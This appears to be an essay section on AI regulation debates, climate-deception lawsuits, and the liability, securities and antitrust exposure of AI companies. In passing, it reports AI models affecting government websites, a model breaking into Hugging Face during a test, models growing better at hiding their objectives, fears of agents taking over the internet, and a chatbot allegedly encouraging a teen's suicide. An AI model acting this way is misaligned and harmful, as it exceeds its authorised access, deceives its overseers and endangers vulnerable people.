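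Anthropic's competitors don't quite fit the "chilly reception" outside the company that Terry (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. The objections came mainly from people outside these companies, who disagreed with each other.

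**Dave Karpf** thinks the industry should have no part in setting its own pace. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, in which companies would accept evaluators voluntarily. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors can do their job only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic offers around $400,000 for some junior jobs, and he argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of an employee's salary would eventually apply to work there, while one earning the same would depend on the people who fund the industry. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

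In the November outline, Amodei partly answers Karpf by asking Congress to make evaluators compulsory, but he doesn't settle who would pay them. Congress could settle this by, for example, charging the companies a fee and letting an agency choose and pay the evaluators. Karpf also complains more broadly that Amodei's rules would mostly require what Anthropic already does. That is largely true of the evaluators, but Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would require more of it.

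**David Sacks** calls the outline "regulatory capture". He argues that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now making. In October he had made a similar complaint about a draft bill Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI, and that this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley.

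Sacks has a point about the number. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 passed that level before its release in 2023, and computing power has become much cheaper since then. But a legislature can change the threshold and keep the rest of the law. California set its threshold ten times higher in SB 53 and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Exempting small models completely is also risky, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

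**The AI Futures Project** supports the first three elements but thinks the plan as a whole is much too weak. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but the delay would still be far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires.

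Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what the government should control. To block an unsafe model, officials have to judge how safe it is, and Lifland thinks their decisions are bound to be contested because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He still thinks the government should be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust the companies. But he would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. That seems easier to enforce, because inspectors can measure computing power better than anyone can yet measure safety.

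Sacks and Lifland could both be right. A testing rule might be expensive for a small company and still barely slow down a large one.

### How a warning can help a bill, or hurt it

In the 1990s, a senator who opposed a climate bill could use the simplest argument for doing nothing, that the industry's experts doubted the science. Because Anthropic and OpenAI have issued warnings, an opponent of an AI bill can't say that about them. The warnings also let politicians who vote to regulate AI companies say that the companies asked for it, which makes the vote look less hostile to business. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in the week of Amodei's essay that there was "no path forward without regulation".

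But many politicians are tired of the warnings. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even officials who like AI wished its founders would be quiet and build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei complaining about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis of Utah said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. These politicians are reacting to the people giving the warnings, which can hurt even a reasonable bill.

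Anthropic has made this worse by being hard to follow. Amodei did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites when he attended the White House meeting in late September. The company told officials about them on October 8 and disclosed them publicly the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews.

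Anthropic's draft bill included federal pre-emption of state laws, which the company had broadly opposed unless it came with strict federal rules. The bill also defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. People reacted badly to the number, although California and other states already had similar definitions. A senior Anthropic official withdrew parts of the bill, and trust in the company fell further.

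Other companies' opposition has probably done more damage than any of this. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes how spending in the midterm campaigns split along the industry's divisions over regulation. Oil companies mostly opposed climate policy together until BP left the Global Climate Coalition. AI companies have been divided from the start, so a politician can find an AI executive to support almost any position.

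The warnings seem to have put frontier AI on governments' agendas sooner than its visible effects would have. They have had much less influence on whether the resulting measures are binding. That has depended more on who held office and how hard other companies fought them.

### Who argues for waiting, and do they sound like the oil industry?

Casper and colleagues compare recent arguments about AI with older ones about tobacco and climate change. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation pays for biased science and tells the public that there isn't enough evidence to act yet. They also print three quotations with the subject removed and ask readers to guess which are about AI.

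Three objections to acting on tobacco, global warming and AI are hard to tell apart. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer, who later spoke at the Global Climate Coalition's press conference, wrote in a 1990 paper that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In a 2024 letter to Newsom about SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

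Some of the people who make this argument about AI have money at stake. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only when they understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Casper and colleagues also examined a 2024 article in which seventeen experts called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Five had company ties that the article did not disclose, and one was Meta's vice president of AI research. Like Mobil's failure to say who had paid for its economic studies, the omission kept readers from judging the advice properly.

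Others have no obvious financial reason. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the risk are meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If Singer had said this about the climate in 1990, it would have been misleading, because scientists already had decades of measurements and well-tested physics. It can be a fair description of the evidence on AI, because no figure for the chance of extinction has anything so solid behind it.

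When someone asks for more evidence, their support for rules that would produce it is therefore a better test of whether the request is an excuse than its wording is. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these supply the missing evidence and usually cost much less. Of the 15 process measures they list, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five as of February 2025. The United States had fully adopted one, a government AI safety institute, and was at risk of losing it.

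By this test, Anthropic's position in 2023 and 2024 was reasonable, because it also thought the evidence was too thin for detailed rules and supported disclosure in the meantime. The House Republicans who voted in 2025 to ban state AI laws fail the test, because the ban would have blocked the disclosure laws too.

The argument about China most closely matches the oil industry's record. The Global Climate Coalition demanded that developing countries cut emissions too, and Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI partly because of Chinese competition. The concern is real in both cases. The obvious remedy is an agreement, but the coalition spent years fighting the one proposed. Trump has rejected calls for cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), though Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline for the two countries to report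 AI incidents.

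## What difference does a record of knowledge make in court?

A company may have to pay for harm even if no legislature has regulated its product, because the people it harmed can sue. American cities and states have been suing oil companies over warming since 2017, often quoting Exxon's old memos. How much the memos help depends on the kind of claim.

### Four kinds of claim

State consumer protection laws forbid companies from misleading buyers about things likely to affect their choices. In many states the attorney general can win without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular buyer believed what it said.

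Investor fraud concerns what a company tells people who buy its shares. A false or incomplete statement counts only if it is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly changed the overall picture. Under some laws the investor must also prove intent.

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn users about dangers it knew about or should have known about, unless they are obvious. A plaintiff could therefore win without an internal memo by showing that the danger was described in scientific journals. A memo still helps, because the company can no longer claim it didn't know, and a jury may add punitive damages.

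Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion accident. The expected loss is $50 million, so the company should have paid for the safeguard. Juries rarely do this sum, but if a company's own staff wrote down the 1 percent, its lawyers can hardly argue that nobody saw the accident coming.

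### Why the oil suits are about deception

In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a suit by several states against power companies over their emissions. The justices held that Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of limiting carbon dioxide, so federal judges could not set their own limits. They left open whether people could sue under state law. Cities have since relied on state law, and many present their cases as being about what oil companies told the public, which is much easier to do with the companies' internal documents.

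Honolulu sued Sunoco, ExxonMobil, BP and others in 2020. Hawaii's Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in an opinion by its chief justice (Recktenwald, 2023). The opinion lists the city's five claims: two kinds of nuisance, trespass, negligent failure to warn, and "strict liability" failure to warn. Under strict liability, the city does not have to prove that the companies were careless.

Honolulu argues that the companies knew their fuel would warm the planet and misled the public about it. As a result, the city says, people burned more fuel than they otherwise would have, which made the warming worse and left Honolulu to pay for the damage. Exxon's memos are strong evidence of what that company knew, but they don't show how much less fuel people would have burned if they had heard the truth. The evidence that the industry changed public belief is weak, and Americans have kept buying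 plenty of petrol since they learned about warming.

Boulder's case against Suncor and ExxonMobil will probably decide how many of these suits can continue. In May 2025 Colorado's highest court ruled five to two that federal law did not block claims that the companies had misled the public (Reuters, *Colorado top court allows Boulder to sue Exxon, Suncor over climate change*, 2025). The companies appealed, arguing that emissions are a national issue, and the US Supreme Court took the case. President Trump's administration supported the companies, warning that otherwise every locality could sue "essentially anyone in the world" (Fortune, 2026).

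At the hearing on October 5, Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was "about deception and about producers", not emissions. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that much of the questioning treated the case as a pollution dispute. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to earlier ones against tobacco and opioid companies and called it "Chapter 3". The industry's lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, answered that it was "a different book", because the harms from warming are spread across the world.

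Whitehurst and Daly (2026) report in *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits* that Chief Justice John Roberts questioned both sides. He asked what would happen if a town in every state sued, but also pointed out that state courts already hear many cases about products sold nationwide.

In August, a group of experts sent the justices a history of the companies' knowledge and denial, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Experts File Friend-of-the-Court Brief* (2026). The justices did not have to decide what Exxon knew, so at this stage the history can help Boulder mainly by persuading them that the suit really is about deception.

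The court had not ruled by early December. A clear win for the companies could end dozens of similar suits. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns oil shares, withdrew from the case, so the other eight could split evenly. Colorado's ruling would then stand, but it would not bind other states. The justices could also decide that they lack the power to hear the case until the Colorado courts have finished with it. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, told Drugmand that the companies' broadest theory "had a bad day" and that a tie or a dismissal was plausible. He based this on the justices' questions, which don't reliably predict their votes.

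Even a win for the companies in the Boulder case might not end every suit. Lisa Cataldo, the judge in the Honolulu case, refused in May to wait for the Boulder ruling. The Center for Climate Integrity's *Judges reject Big Oil’s attempts to pause climate accountability cases* (2026) quotes her as calling it "unclear" whether a ruling about emissions would end her case, since lower courts had found that her case was about deception. The centre, which campaigns for such suits, also reports that Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to block them altogether.

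Other state judges, including some in Maryland, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, dismissed several climate suits in 2025, largely because the plaintiffs could not tie their harms to emissions within the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Plaintiffs Push New Cases Forward Despite Year of Losses* (2026).

### Massachusetts and New York

Massachusetts has an easier case to prove. It is accusing ExxonMobil of unfair and deceptive practices rather than asking it to pay for floods, so it doesn't have to trace any particular damage back to an advertisement. The state's attorney general sued in October 2019, alleging that the company had misled consumers about its products and investors about the risks of climate change.

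ExxonMobil has mainly defended itself on free speech grounds. It said it had made its statements "to influence policymakers and the public on energy policy", and invoked a state law against suits that punish people for petitioning the government. In 2022 the state's highest court held that this law does not apply to cases the attorney general brings (Climate Litigation Database, *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*). The ruling did not settle whether the First Amendment protects the statements. The amendment probably protects an advertorial against the Kyoto treaty better than an advertisement for petrol, because courts give political speech more protection than commercial speech.

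New York's case against ExxonMobil shows that an embarrassing history may count for little in court. The state began investigating the company in 2015, after journalists published the memos, but by the trial in October 2019 the argument was about accounting. ExxonMobil used "proxy costs", or guesses at how much future climate rules might add to the price of emitting carbon dioxide. E&E News' *N.Y. loses 'round one,' but fight against Big Oil isn't over* explains that the state accused the company of telling shareholders one set of figures while using another for its own decisions. ExxonMobil said both sets were legitimate and properly disclosed.

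On the last day of the trial, the state dropped two of its four claims without explanation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case*, the dropped claims were that the company had schemed to mislead investors and that investors had relied on the figures. The state did not have to prove intent for the other two claims, but it still lost. In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (Ostrager, 2019), the judge found no misstatement that would have mattered enough to a reasonable investor. He added that this was a securities case and that he was not absolving the company of contributing to climate change. The 1982 writings of Exxon's scientists could not show that its shareholders had misunderstood a carbon price three decades later.

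| Case | Main accusation | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| New York v. ExxonMobil | Misleading investors | ExxonMobil won at trial, December 2019 |
| Massachusetts v. ExxonMobil | Misleading consumers and investors | Still in dispute in state court, May 2026 |
| Connecticut v. ExxonMobil | Misleading consumers | Judge let the case proceed to the exchange of evidence, November 2025 |
| Honolulu v. Sunoco and others | Failure to warn, nuisance, trespass | Exchanging evidence before trial, May 2026 |
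| Boulder v. Suncor and ExxonMobil | Nuisance, trespass, deception | Argued at the US Supreme Court in October 2026, no ruling by early December |

### When the company announced the danger itself

A plaintiff would struggle to persuade a judge that Anthropic hid its fear that AI could cause human extinction. A consumer or investor who sued an AI company for concealment would have to find something narrower that the company knew but didn't disclose.

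The warnings would be more useful to someone suing for negligence. American courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. But a company's own statements don't count as hearsay when its opponent uses them, so a lawyer could read Amodei's essays to a jury. The federal rule also covers what employees said about their work while they held the job, which might let in Evan Hubinger's post about a more than 10 percent chance of extinction.

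That much is settled law, but we can only guess how a jury would treat the warnings. A defendant is liable only if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, and a fear that AI may kill everyone has little to do with a chatbot that gives someone bad medical advice. Amodei's fear of a swarm of agents taking over the internet is much closer to a case about hacked servers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a model to attack an outside company during a test.

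A public warning also does little to protect a company from people who never received it. If an AI agent empties the bank account of someone who has never used AI, the victim didn't accept that risk by reading about it in the news. In most states, a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design the maker could reasonably have made safer.

Congress gave cigarette companies some legal protection when it required warning labels. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal labeling law blocked many claims that the companies should have warned smokers more strongly, but not claims that they had lied. AI companies have no such law to rely on.

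Suits over harm to chatbot users show how much a general warning can differ from a useful one. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

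On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote on its website that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Altman had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, but no parent could have learned about this weakness from it. If OpenAI's staff knew about the problem before April 2025, a document showing that would be much like one of Exxon's memos, in that it would record a specific finding about what happens when people use the product normally. The parents would still have to prove that a warning or a better design would have saved their son.

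Courts are also still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

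All of these claims require a living plaintiff and a company with enough money to pay. In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed changing the law to get around this. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, juries could add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. Companies would then have a reason to prevent disasters too big for anyone to collect damages afterward. But juries would have to estimate that larger risk, which even METR's staff find very hard to do.

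### What AI companies tell investors

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over a materially false or incomplete prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's long list of risks therefore protects it quite well against a shareholder who later claims that it didn't disclose the risk of a catastrophe.

A warning to investors would protect a company much less if it described as a possibility something that had already happened. A New York judge compared this kind of warning to telling a hiking companion to watch for a ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Its shareholders sued, saying the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. In 2023 the federal appeals court for California and eight other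 states let much of the case go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

Anthropic avoided the problem in at least one place, where it wrote that its models had already become better at concealing their objectives. Most of what it wrote about extinction is opinion, which is harder to challenge. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in such a document can be misleading if the company doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private could therefore matter to investors if someone found documents to support it.

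A user who was hurt could quote the same prospectus against Anthropic to show what the company foresaw. The document gives users little warning, because hardly any of them will read 335 pages written for investors.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Six days after Amodei called for pacing, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to it. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

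The plaintiffs say the companies reached the agreement largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay the day it came out. They also cite the July letter from AI employees as an early sign of coordination. They don't object to one company slowing down alone, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of extinction but thinks AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies control its safety.

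The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Four executives praising the same idea in public doesn't establish who would slow down, by how much, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman helped the plaintiffs somewhat by writing that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin work on reassuring others about safety, though he could have meant work that OpenAI would do by itself.

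The companies had not commented when Huamani reported the suit, but their obvious defence is that they had no agreement. Their actions since then fit that defence fairly well, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced their later delays separately, at different times and for different reasons.

If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, safety would be a weaker defense than it sounds. A society of professional engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, holding that arguments against competition itself belong before Congress. An agreement among AI companies to train models more slowly looks similar. Agreements on common safety tests would be easier to defend, since courts have often accepted reasonable industry standards. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for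 a law.

Companies have also been sued for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment to reduce car pollution, and they settled that year. If AI companies made such an agreement, though, they would be delaying the source of the danger rather than a remedy for it.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance,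 the companies could learn which conversations the government would not challenge, but their subscribers could still sue.
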